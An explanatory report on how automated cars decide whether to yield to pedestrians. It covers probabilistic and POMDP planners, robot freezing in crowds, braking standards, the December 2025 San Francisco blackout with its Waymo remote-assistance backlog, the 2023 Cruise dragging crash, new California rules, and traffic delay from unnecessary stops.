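Under a worst-case rule, the car acts on the highest probability that the developer considers plausible instead of the average. If all five networks give 0.05%, the car still carries on, but if one of them gives 0.25%, the cost of carrying on becomes 2.5 and the car yields. Disagreement between the networks therefore directly affects the decision. This is a reasonable precaution when nobody knows how well the predictor works, for instance in a company's first weeks in a new city. It is awkward as a permanent rule because the result depends on how many networks the developer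 happened to train, since adding a sixth can raise the maximum but never lower it.

### Planning with a hidden variable

A planner that uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) accounts for the value of waiting without a separate rule. It keeps a "belief", a probability for each possible value of what the sensors cannot measure. For each action the car could take, the planner simulates what might happen next, what the sensors would detect, how the belief would change and which action would then be best. Slowing down can be the best option despite the delay because it leads to better choices later.

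In Hsu and colleagues' POMDP, the main hidden variable is whether the pedestrian expects the car or themselves to go first. A second is whether the pedestrian is reckless or cautious. When the time gap is small, a reckless pedestrian who plans to go first sticks to that plan with probability 0.30 at each step, and a cautious one with probability 0.14. If the car started with even odds on the two types and could see the pedestrian stick to the plan, Bayes' rule would raise the probability of recklessness to 68%. In practice the car has to infer the plan from position and speed, so its belief shifts more slowly. The researchers chose the 0.30 and 0.14 themselves, and say psychological experiments could improve them.

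The planner gets a large penalty if the car and the pedestrian are on the crosswalk together, and a reward for speed. It gets no reward for inferring the pedestrian's intent, so information is useful only when it improves the driving.

In simulation, the car was less conservative than human drivers, who tend to slow down first and then decide. It kept up a moderately high speed for a model with a top speed of 3 m/s (under 7 mph). Cautious pedestrians slowed and let it pass, while reckless ones sped up. Hsu and colleagues interpret this as efficient communication. Another possible explanation is that the reward contains no term for the pedestrian's time, so the car isn't penalized for making cautious people wait. When the car could flash its headlights to let the pedestrian go first, it did so often, despite a penalty, and both got across more efficiently. However, the simulated pedestrians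 always understood the signal, and real ones may not.

The researchers also ran 46 trials with a real car and a manikin mounted on a remote-controlled car. A camera on a lamp post looked for the manikin once the car was within 70 metres. If the manikin was approaching the crossing, the car slowed to 3 m/s, and the POMDP took over only in the last 14 metres. At that speed, with half a second's delay and the strongest braking the planner could choose (2 m/s²), the car needs less than 4 metres to stop. Much of the safety must therefore have come from the fixed rule that slowed the car beforehand. The trials show that the method runs on a real vehicle, with at most 0.2 seconds for each planning step. They are too few to establish a collision rate, because even 46 trials without a collision would be compatible with a rate of about 6%.

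Dang has since combined a POMDP with behavioural game theory, which models people as reasoning only a few steps ahead. The car updates its estimate of how rationally the pedestrian is behaving during the encounter. In simulation, the car drove more smoothly than the human drivers had in the virtual reality experiments.

### Setting caution in metres

A developer can also adjust a vehicle's caution without estimating the probability that a pedestrian will cross. Chao (2019), in *Autonomous Driving*, described such a policy for Autonomoose, the University of Waterloo's research car. The software estimates when the people on the crosswalk will clear it and when the next person will step onto it. If the crosswalk will be clear in five seconds and the next person will arrive in ten, the car goes only if it can get through in the five seconds between.

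Two settings control how assertive the car is. One moves a dividing line across the crosswalk. The car waits until the whole crosswalk is clear on the most cautious setting, in line with guidance from Ontario's transport ministry, and ignores people on the far half who are walking away from it on the most assertive. In simulation, adjusting the line changed the smallest gap between pedestrians that the car would drive through by about five metres.

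The other setting is the radius of a circle around the middle of the crosswalk. If someone at the kerb is inside the circle and not walking away, the software assumes they are about to cross, and the car stops. If someone is standing almost still just outside it, the software calculates that they will take a very long time to arrive, and the car goes. In effect, p jumps from near zero to one within a single step. When Chao extended the circle two metres onto the pavement, the car braked for people who were only walking along the street.

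To compare the policy with human driving, Chao filmed a campus crosswalk from a drone for an hour. In 56 encounters, drivers set off when the pedestrian was on average 3.4 metres into the 8.5-metre-wide road. The average driver was about as assertive as the car's most assertive setting. The comparison helps us judge what other road users expect, but an hour of film from one crosswalk can't show that driving like this is safe.

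One case in the simulations suggests some caution. A pedestrian walked past the middle of the road, turned back, and then turned round again. At the most cautious setting the car waited, but at the most assertive setting it started forward each time the person seemed to be leaving. If the person kept doing this, the car crept onto the crosswalk and from then on stopped responding to them.

Like the car in the earlier calculation, Autonomoose slows within 30 metres of any crosswalk, even an empty one, to give its sensors more time. Slowing delays every trip a little, but it does not depend on any prediction being right.

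### When no path passes the safety test

Under a worst-case rule, a planner would brake unless it was certain that nobody could get into the car's path. At 30 mph, a car 37 metres from a crosswalk will reach it in 2.7 seconds. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 3.8 metres in that time. The planner would therefore have to brake for everyone within 3.8 metres of the car's path, which on many streets includes most of the pavement. This zone would grow if the planner looked further ahead.

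Robots moving through crowds can run into what roboticists call the freezing robot problem. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how, once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops completely or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

Trautman and Krause concluded that predictive uncertainty has "little to do" with robots freezing in dense crowds, although it seems the obvious cause. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) uses the term "uncertainty explosion" for what happens when the predicted zones around all the people grow and merge until they cover every way through. But even a robot that knew exactly where each person was going to walk could freeze if its planner had no model of cooperation. The paths that people would take if the robot were not there may leave no gap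 wide enough for it. Real people shift a little to let one another through, and a planner that leaves this out never finds the gap that would have opened.

Experiments in real crowds support the point about cooperation. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* reports that a planner that did not model mutual avoidance behaved unsafely more than three times as often as a cooperative planner that did, and was also less efficient. At about one person per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as humans steering the robot remotely.

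The lesson only partly applies to cars. A small robot that wrongly predicts someone will make room may bump into them at walking pace, while a car may kill them. Pedestrians also often have priority at a crosswalk, so a car that waits for a long stream of people is behaving correctly. It has frozen only if it keeps waiting when a careful driver could safely go. Better prediction can fix this if the planner overestimates where people might go, but predicting each person's movement separately won't help if the planner doesn't account for how people respond to the car.

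### Testing for both errors

A developer who is uncomfortable putting a price on a missed pedestrian can set limits instead. Chen, Zhao and Peng (2017), in *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Encountering Pedestrians at Unsignalized Crossings*, proposed that a driving strategy should pass evaluation only if its crash rate and passing time both stay below chosen maximums. They recorded 2,973 encounters at a crossing in Ann Arbor, using sensors on university buses, and modeled how pedestrians adjust their walking speed to an oncoming vehicle. They then simulated a driving strategy's encounters with pedestrians and compared its passing times with those of a simulated human driver.

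The demonstration had only 50 runs, each with one pedestrian and an initial vehicle speed of 5 m/s. That is enough to measure delay but not safety, because a strategy that hit one pedestrian in 100 would have a 60% chance of completing all 50 runs without a collision.

Chen and colleagues also noticed that a car can pass the pedestrian test run by Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating programme, even if it is far too cautious in ordinary traffic. This is because the test involves a single pedestrian who suddenly enters the car's path.

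The US braking standard, FMVSS 127, tests for both errors, but it covers emergency braking just before a collision, not the earlier decision to yield. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires cars to avoid adult and child mannequins in several situations, including one where a child walks out from behind parked cars as the test car approaches at up to 50 km/h. To test for false activation, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate and between two parked cars. Automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to the deceleration from the driver's own braking.

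Carmakers currently have until September 2029 to comply with FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking. On 24 November 2026 the US road safety regulator proposed delaying the deadline to September 2031, citing, among other reasons, current systems' trouble at high speed and in low light (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). A safety group called the delay unnecessary (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). An industry lawsuit against the standard was still on hold in April (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

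NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and its dangers. Neither of the current false-activation tests includes a pedestrian, so a car that braked hard for every person standing at the kerb could pass both.

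## Is stopping a safe fallback?

Stopping is usually safest for a pedestrian directly in front of the car, but it can endanger other people, and the danger grows the longer the car blocks a lane. A stop of a few seconds can cause a rear-end crash or lead another driver to overtake while someone is crossing. A stop of several minutes can hold up an ambulance, and the problem is much worse if a single cause stops hundreds of cars at once. Pulling over clears the lane but requires the car to move, and in a 2023 crash a car dragged an injured woman along the road as it pulled over.

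### A few seconds at the crosswalk

The risk of being hit from behind depends mostly on how hard the car brakes. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 mph and another driver is following one second behind, a gap of about 13 metres. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the car stops gently, at 3 m/s², the driver can avoid it by braking at about 4 m/s². If the car stops hard, at 7 m/s², the driver would have to brake at nearly 15 m/s² to avoid a collision, which is more than an ordinary car's brakes can deliver. A false stop is therefore much safer if the car starts braking early enough to stop gently.

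*Assessment of Pedestrian Safety and Driver Behavior Near an Automated Vehicle* (Morris, Craig and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found a higher risk of rear-end crashes with automated vehicles. That finding doesn't establish how many of those crashes followed a false stop.

Stopping can also endanger the pedestrian. On a road with two lanes in the same direction, a vehicle that stops at a crosswalk can hide the person crossing from drivers in the next lane. If one of those drivers keeps going, which traffic engineers call a "multiple threat pass", the pedestrian may be hit even though the automated vehicle yielded correctly.

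Morris and colleagues studied this around the Med City Mover, an automated shuttle that ran in downtown Rochester, Minnesota, with an operator on board and a top speed of about 11 mph. They observed traffic on 27 days at seven intersections, some with signals and some without. They also rode in the shuttle and in an ordinary car on the same route to compare how other drivers behaved around each.

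The shuttle yielded to pedestrians significantly more often than human drivers did. But drivers were significantly more likely to make a multiple threat pass around it, both when it turned right at a signal and when it went straight through a crosswalk without a signal. On every part of the route, they overtook it more often than they overtook the researchers' car. Queues also formed more often behind the shuttle, and at the right turn they explained some but not all of the extra overtaking.

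Three follow-up experiments looked for the causes:

- At the Minnesota State Fair, 85 people watched simulated drives and chose whether to pass the vehicle ahead. They passed more often when it was slower. It made no difference whether it looked like the shuttle or like a passenger van.
- In an online survey of 242 people, flashing hazard lights misled more respondents about what the shuttle was doing than a turn signal or a written message did. At the fair, people had often taken the hazard lights to mean loading or unloading.
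- In a driving simulator, 46 people followed the shuttle. Those who saw a rear screen with a pedestrian icon and text were almost twice as likely to stop and wait as those who saw hazard lights, and almost 40% less likely to make a multiple threat pass.

Morris and colleagues concluded that the shuttle posed no direct risk to pedestrians but an indirect one. They observed risky passes rather than injuries, and an 11 mph shuttle annoys drivers in ways that a robotaxi moving with the traffic would not. The experiments on signals probably apply better to robotaxis, because a driver behind one also has to guess why it has stopped. A false stop could even endanger someone who was only standing at the kerb, if they take it as an invitation to cross and walk into the next lane.

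### Minutes in a live lane

A long stop affects people beyond the crosswalk. San Francisco officials were recording unexpected robotaxi stops before the state allowed Waymo and Cruise to expand in August 2023. Cruise did not disclose how long its stops lasted, but the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) shows that they ranged from minutes to hours in the city's records. The officials also noted that eye contact, a gesture or a few words with a human driver are much faster than any substitute.

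*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how firefighters get an automated vehicle out of their way. They first try to direct the car with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can drive it out of the way.

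The roboticist Rodney Brooks, quoted in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*, expected other drivers to go around a single stalled Waymo but thought that several stalled at a busy intersection would cause serious problems.

### The San Francisco outage of 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it should proceed and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests for confirmation formed a backlog.

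Waymo (2026) later gave its account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, and SFMTA replied on behalf of the city's transport, fire, police and emergency departments. Together they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation. They have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic so that more units can get in. |
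| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation climb well above normal, and answers slow down. |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and gets stuck behind a disabled Waymo. It arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a building fire, and the city sends robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area. A Waymo blocks one of the fire units. |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher trying to get that car moved is still on hold with Waymo. |
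| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and starts parking or recalling its cars. |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of problem vehicles than at any other time that day. |

Suspending the service did not clear the streets quickly, because cars already stuck stayed where they were. Waymo's explanation doesn't easily account for the first blocked fire crew, which met the car more than two hours before the surge in requests.

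Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the state's definition of a "stoppage event", a stop of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Some accounts misreported these stops as 1,500 stalled cars, more than the number of cars in the area. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In about 60 cases someone had to retrieve the car. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city counted at least four.

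The figures don't measure how much of the congestion Waymo caused. Some of the 1,593 stops were unrelated to dark signals, and some cars may have been sitting in traffic jams that would have formed anyway. SFMTA found 42 separate reports of trouble with automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA thinks 42 is a serious undercount because staff were too busy to write reports.

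City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of the two hours and 36 minutes of calls on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers had little time to spare, because the city's emergency line was handling about 40% more calls than usual that day, mostly unrelated to robotaxis.

### Why the requests arrived together

Automated cars normally need help for unrelated reasons, such as an odd delivery van or a fallen branch. A small team of remote assistants can support a large fleet because the cars rarely need help at the same time. But a blackout gives every car in the area the same reason to request help at once.

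Suppose a fleet of 800 cars shares 20 remote assistants, each car asks for help once every two hours, and each answer takes one minute. The fleet then makes about 6.7 requests a minute, which keeps about seven assistants busy on average. If the requests are independent, the chance that all 20 are busy is well under one in 10,000.

Now suppose a blackout makes each car ask after every 20 minutes of driving. The 20 assistants can answer only 20 requests a minute, and the queue grows until so many cars are waiting that the remaining ones ask no faster than that. If W is the wait in minutes, each car goes through a cycle of 20 minutes' driving, W minutes' waiting and one minute's help, so

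800 / (20 + W + 1) = 20,

which gives a wait of 19 minutes. Requests per hour of driving have risen sixfold, the wait has gone from almost nothing to 19 minutes, and about half the fleet is standing still.

The company would need nearly twice as many assistants to keep up. If it could instead halve how often the cars request help, the average wait would fall to a minute or two at most, so reducing unnecessary requests can be as effective as hiring.

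The example has 40 cars for each assistant. Waymo's ratio seems similar. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, though it isn't clear how many of the operators work at any one time.

Real queues can be worse than this. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the outage. An assistant who answers the second car in a line can't get it moving until the first one moves. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith also speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays escalate beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. He wrote this before Waymo had explained what happened.

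Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that other experts at first suspected the cars had lost their cellular connection. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, although a spokesperson had earlier said that connectivity problems contributed. A complete loss of connection would be worse than a backlog, because adding assistants would not help.

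Dark traffic signals triggered the stops on 20 December, and there is no evidence that doubt about whether pedestrians would cross played any part. The outage is relevant because the cars stopped and asked a human for help, as some designs do when a pedestrian's intent is unclear. Pedestrians could cause a similar surge in requests if, for example, a parade filled the kerbs along dozens of streets, or a faulty software update made every car less sure about people standing still. A company that wants to use remote assistance for pedestrians should plan for its busiest hour and give the car something sensible to do if nobody answers.

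### Waymo's changes and the critics' replies

Waymo told the commission that it had added an alert for sudden jumps in requests about dark signals, so that staff can react sooner. It can now also mark a region as blacked out and send that information to cars there, which then request confirmation less often. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company apologised for the disruption and said it had improved its staffing for major incidents. It also described a system for deciding which problems to handle first, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026).

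City supervisors were not satisfied. Waymo's representatives gave no figure for the extra staff and would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into the cars' software. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected to relying on assistants as far away as the Philippines in an emergency. Waymo's Chinmay Jain replied that their location had made no difference, which is plausible if the problem was the length of the queue.

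The disagreement about data is harder to dismiss. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo refused in January to give the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the total three weeks later, but not how long each stop lasted or where it happened. SFMTA wants those details because the total counts a two-minute stop on a side street the same as a 40-minute stop outside a fire station. It also wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet and joint exercises to test them.

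Waymo's fixes should work well in another blackout of the same kind, but less well in an earthquake or a phone network failure. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, rejected the idea that the outage was an unforeseeable "edge case", since California loses power so often. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues to address in the current rulemaking.

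Under J3016, a car at automation level 4 must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, whereas level 3 relies on a person who is ready to take over. Smith says level 3 is arguably the better label for a car that simply pauses in a live lane, in a way a human driver would not, until a remote assistant replies. On this view, the cars that waited at dark intersections had not reached a safe fallback.

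### Pulling over

Leaving the lane avoids most of these problems, and a careful human driver would normally do it. But the car first has to confirm that its path and the space under the car are clear.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph, before stopping again with her underneath. She was badly hurt.

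The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and published its report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to respond by leaving the traffic lane. One camera captured the woman's legs, and the software briefly detected them but did not track her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

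Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a collision like this one. Pulling over was a reasonable response to a side impact, which is how the software had classified the collision. But the software should not have relied on that classification when the person in front of the car had just disappeared from view. A car that has hit something and can't account for a pedestrian should stay still, even if it blocks the road.

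Where a car pulls over also matters, because a stop that keeps it out of drivers' way can block cyclists. In a lawsuit described by Maxwell (2026) in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, a San Francisco cyclist alleges that she suffered brain and spinal injuries in a collision involving Waymo cars that were blocking a bike lane.

### Passengers in a stopped car

Waymo tells riders to stay seated with their seatbelts on if the car can't continue, but they may get out if they think that's best. Support staff contact riders when the software detects an interruption. This works well at the kerb, but in a live lane a passenger has to choose between staying in a stationary car that another vehicle could hit and walking through traffic.

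Staying inside the car is not always safe either. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes a passenger left helpless and in danger while people vandalised the car. Maxwell mentions another who climbed out a window after a Waymo drove into floodwater. State regulators asked Waymo for more information about protecting riders during disruptions, which the company supplied in May (CPUC, 2026).

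### Blocked roads in 2026

Long stops have continued since the blackout, for a variety of reasons. On 1 March a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. In May a driver posted a video of two Waymos that would not move at a traffic light. She said she had waited 50 minutes and ten green lights before calling the emergency services, according to Motor1's *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'*. (That would mean five minutes between greens, which is unusually long, so one of the numbers may be wrong.)

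On 4 July, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and needed towing, though ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported no injuries. Like the blackout, the traffic affected many cars at once, but a system for marking blackouts would not have helped. In November, several more Waymos stalled when the city's streets flooded, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). Stopping short of deep water is sensible, but the stopped car then obstructs other traffic.

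The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, concluded in July that driverless cars showed a "pattern" of interfering with first responders, and it demanded that their makers find a solution (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*).

Waymo responds that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, and that its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. If that figure is right, it is a strong argument for the cars overall. But crash statistics don't count patients who get worse while waiting for a late ambulance.

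### What the rules require of a stopped car

California now has detailed rules about this. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted them in April 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026). The main requirements appear in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026):

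- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
- Local emergency officials can close an area to automated vehicles, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of getting the message.
- First responders must have access to a manual override so that they can move a car themselves.
- Companies must report immobilised vehicles and hard braking to the DMV.

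The 30-second rule directly addresses the 53-minute call. The two-minute rule is weaker than it sounds because its deadline applies to when the company tells the cars to leave, not when they leave. A car that is boxed in or waiting for a remote assistant can receive the instruction and still be unable to move away.

The reporting rule will produce better evidence about long stops, but probably not about most false stops for pedestrians, which can happen without hard braking or immobilisation. For example, a car may brake gently, wait 20 seconds for someone who was never going to cross, and then drive on.

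Another state law, SB 1246, lets local authorities fine a company up to $10,000 when its car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and requires stronger support from operators from 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). Of the three cases the San Francisco fire department recorded during the blackout, only the ambulance's 40-minute delay clearly exceeded 30 minutes. Half an hour is a very long delay in a medical emergency or a fire, so the fine will apply only in extreme cases.

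EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported that Texas is also introducing licences and mandatory emergency plans after robotaxis blocked responders there. Proposed federal standards would address the same problem, according to Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026).

The draft guidance for the pending UN regulation would allow a stop in the lane, and California's requirements mostly concern what the company does after a car has stopped. Developers can therefore largely decide when a car should wait in its lane and when it should look for a better place to stop.

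## What do unnecessary stops cost traffic?

A false stop delays two or three drivers by a few seconds each on a quiet street, but it can delay more than 20 on a road near capacity. Data from real fleets show that automated cars often take longer than human drivers to clear an intersection, but the data don't include false stops for pedestrians. Simulation results conflict on whether automated cars will speed up or slow down traffic, mainly because researchers assume different gaps between vehicles.

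### One false stop

Suppose an automated car travelling at 30 mph stops for someone at the kerb who is only reading messages. It brakes gently at 3 m/s², waits 5.4 seconds, then accelerates back to 30 mph at 2 m/s². Compared with driving straight past, the car loses 2.2 seconds while braking, 5.4 while waiting and 3.4 while accelerating, or 11 seconds in all.

If there is only one lane in the car's direction, the drivers behind lose time too. The total is

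total delay = r²q / (2(1 − q/s))

where r is the blockage time, q is the arrival rate and s is the discharge rate, at which a queue drives off once the way is clear. A typical discharge rate is 1,800 vehicles an hour, or one every two seconds. With both rates in vehicles per second, the answer is in vehicle-seconds. (One vehicle held up for ten seconds counts the same as ten vehicles held up for one.)

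The formula is the area of a triangle. While the car blocks the lane, rq vehicles collect. Once it moves off, vehicles leave at rate s while others keep joining at rate q, so the queue takes rq/(s − q) seconds to disappear. A graph of queue length against time rises and falls in a triangle, and the area under it is the total delay. For an 11-second blockage:

| | 600 arrivals an hour | 1,500 arrivals an hour |
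|---|---|---|
| Queue when the car moves off | 1.8 vehicles | 4.6 vehicles |
| Further time until the queue clears | 5.5 s | 55 s |
| Vehicles delayed | about 3 | about 27 |
| Total delay | 15 vehicle-seconds | 151 vehicle-seconds |

The delayed drivers lose 5.5 seconds each on average in both cases. The busy road has ten times as many of them because its queue shrinks by only one vehicle every 12 seconds. (The formula treats traffic as a smooth flow. Counting evenly spaced cars one by one gives totals of about 21 and 157.)

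Drivers leave the front of the queue while others join the back, so the stopped section of traffic moves backwards along the road. Traffic engineers call this a stop-and-go wave. If each stopped vehicle takes up 7.5 metres, the last driver on the busy road stops about 200 metres before the crosswalk, about 40 seconds after the automated car has driven away. Real waves can be worse if drivers react late and brake harder than the car in front, or milder if they leave enough room to brake gently.

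Delay grows with the square of the blockage time, so a stop that lasts twice as long causes four times the delay. If the car only slows from 30 to 20 mph, starting 60 metres before the crosswalk, and speeds up again after it, it loses about two seconds. On the busy road, that causes about 5 vehicle-seconds of delay instead of 151. A two-minute stop, like many of those in the San Francisco outage, would cause 1,800 vehicle-seconds of delay even on the quiet street if nobody could get round the car.

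Engineers use the same calculation for a red light. It is the first part of Webster's formula, the standard estimate of delay at traffic signals. *Integrating Autonomous Vehicles (AVs) into Urban Traffic* (2024), which simulates an intersection in Ankara, includes the formula. For a false stop, the calculation overstates the delay if drivers can change lanes, or if they would have had to wait at the next red light anyway. It understates the delay if the queue backs up into another intersection and blocks traffic there.

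### Many stops on one street

Suppose one automated car in ten makes an 11-second false stop at a particular crosswalk. On the quiet street, with 5% of cars automated, this causes three stops an hour. They add less than a tenth of a second to the average driver's trip, too little to show up in traffic statistics.

If half the cars on the busy road were automated, there would be 75 false stops an hour. They would block the lane for 825 seconds of each hour, nearly a quarter of the time, so only about 1,390 vehicles an hour could pass. Since 1,500 arrive, the queue would grow by more than 100 vehicles an hour until traffic eased or drivers found another route. A city's experience with a few hundred robotaxis is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if half its cars drove the same way.

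### Measurements from real fleets

In *Lateral conflict resolution data derived from Argoverse-2*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2024) at TU Delft analysed recordings made in six cities by test cars from Argo AI, a developer that has since closed. They counted a conflict when at least one of two road users changed speed and the two either passed through the same place within five seconds of each other or came within eight metres. They found 5,337 crossing conflicts that involved an automated car and 16,094 that did not.

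To measure efficiency, they asked how often the same encounter between two cars could repeat if cars from the two directions took turns and everyone kept a safe distance. Dividing an hour by the shortest possible interval gives a flow for each lane:

| Crossing conflicts between cars | Vehicles per lane per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers only | 663 | |
| Automated car went first | 634 | −4.3% |
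| Automated car went second | 573 | −13.5% |

The largest drop, 16.6%, came when an automated car went second in one kind of left turn across oncoming traffic. Human drivers behaved much the same whether they met an automated car or another human, so most of the lost time came from the automated cars' caution. They braked earlier and more gently, and left longer gaps.

Those flow figures cover only cars meeting other cars. For pedestrians, Li and colleagues measured the time between the pedestrian and the car passing the crossing point. When the pedestrian went first, human drivers followed 3.9 seconds later on average and automated cars 5.6. These were not false stops, because the pedestrian did cross. But adding 1.7 seconds to an 11-second blockage raises the total delay by about a third.

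The appendix to the same study converts clearance times into delay, using a formula very close to the one above. For a left-turn lane, the researchers assumed a clearance time of 5.5 seconds for human drivers and 6.5 for automated cars, and a discharge rate of 1,700 vehicles an hour. With 1,200 arrivals an hour, the formula gives a total delay of 4.9 vehicle-seconds per conflict for human drivers and 8.7 for automated cars. One extra second of clearance time raises the delay by nearly 80%. The researchers assumed 100 conflicts an hour, so the difference averages only about 0.3 seconds per vehicle in the lane.

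A second study suggests that much of this depends on the developer. Rahmani, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, compared Waymo and Lyft cars at intersections where every approach has a stop sign. They also studied only encounters between cars, about 2,600 in total. The table shows the average time between the first car clearing the conflict point and the second reaching it:

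| | Human driver goes second | Automated car goes second |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, paths cross | 4.1 s | 5.3 s |
| Waymo, paths merge | 4.0 s | 4.7 s |
| Lyft, paths cross | 4.7 s | 7.4 s |
| Lyft, paths merge | 4.6 s | 7.1 s |

When paths crossed, Waymo's cars left a gap 31% longer than human drivers did, and Lyft's left one 57% longer. Lyft's cars also averaged 2.9 m/s when they went second in these encounters, compared with 3.5 m/s when both drivers were human. Waymo's averaged 3.2 m/s, compared with 3.4 m/s for humans. Human drivers were more likely to take the lead from a Lyft car that had been on course to arrive first. A cautious car can therefore lose time both by leaving a long gap and by losing its turn.

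Rahmani and colleagues criticise the Argo AI study for mixing different kinds of encounter, including cars that had a clear right of way and cars leaving parking areas. They also used a cut-off of ten seconds instead of five, because many automated cars waited longer than five seconds before merging. The shorter cut-off may have excluded some of Argo AI's slowest cases and so understated the loss of efficiency. All these recordings are several years old, though, and Lyft has since sold its self-driving unit.

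Neither study could have measured the traffic delay caused by false stops for pedestrians. The researchers selected only pairs of road users who both passed through the same place, which excluded pedestrians who stayed on the kerb. The results show that automated cars hesitated when there was a real conflict, but not how often they stopped when there was none.

### Why the simulations disagree

Too few cars are automated to observe what happens when most of them are, so researchers simulate it. Ali Hajbabaie and colleagues at NC State found in 2023 that automated vehicles slowed traffic through signalised intersections if they drove conservatively and could not communicate with the signals or with each other. Hajbabaie called relying on a computational model "a limiting factor", but said a field test with a mixed fleet would be difficult, expensive and possibly unsafe.

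Other simulations give more favourable results. Almobayedh, Eustace and Appiah-Kubi (2019), in *Simulation of the Impact of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, modelled an intersection in Dayton, Ohio, and found that automated cars could cut queue delay by about 12% and travel time by about 17%. Makahleh, Noaman and Abdelfatah (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on Signalized Intersections’ Performance*, ran 324 scenarios and found up to 40% less delay when every car was automated. Delay fell most when the cars drove aggressively.

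In the Ankara simulation, when every car was automated and the traffic lights ran on a 60-second cycle, cautious cars raised delay by up to 59% compared with human drivers, while aggressive cars lowered it by up to 28%. Cautious cars also burned the most fuel. Only the driving settings differed between these runs, so the simulation can't show whether automation in general helps or harms traffic.

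Those headline figures also depend on a signal timing that the real intersection doesn't use. With its actual 204-second cycle, aggressive cars shortened queues by 23% instead of 57%, and travel times by 7% instead of 21%.

The most important setting is how closely one car follows another. Almobayedh and colleagues list the values that come with the simulation software VISSIM, which the Ankara and Makahleh teams also used. The cautious profile follows 1.5 seconds behind the car in front, the normal profile 0.9 seconds and the "all-knowing" profile, which requires communication between vehicles, 0.6 seconds. Adding the time that a car takes to cover its own length and the gap it leaves when stationary gives a rough discharge rate at 30 mph. The last column applies the queue formula to the 11-second false stop with 1,500 arrivals an hour, if every driver in the queue follows at that distance:

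| Profile | Following time | Discharge rate per hour | Cost of one false stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.5 s | about 1,850 | 133 vehicle-seconds |
| Normal | 0.9 s | about 2,670 | 58 vehicle-seconds |
| All-knowing | 0.6 s | about 3,570 | 43 vehicle-seconds |

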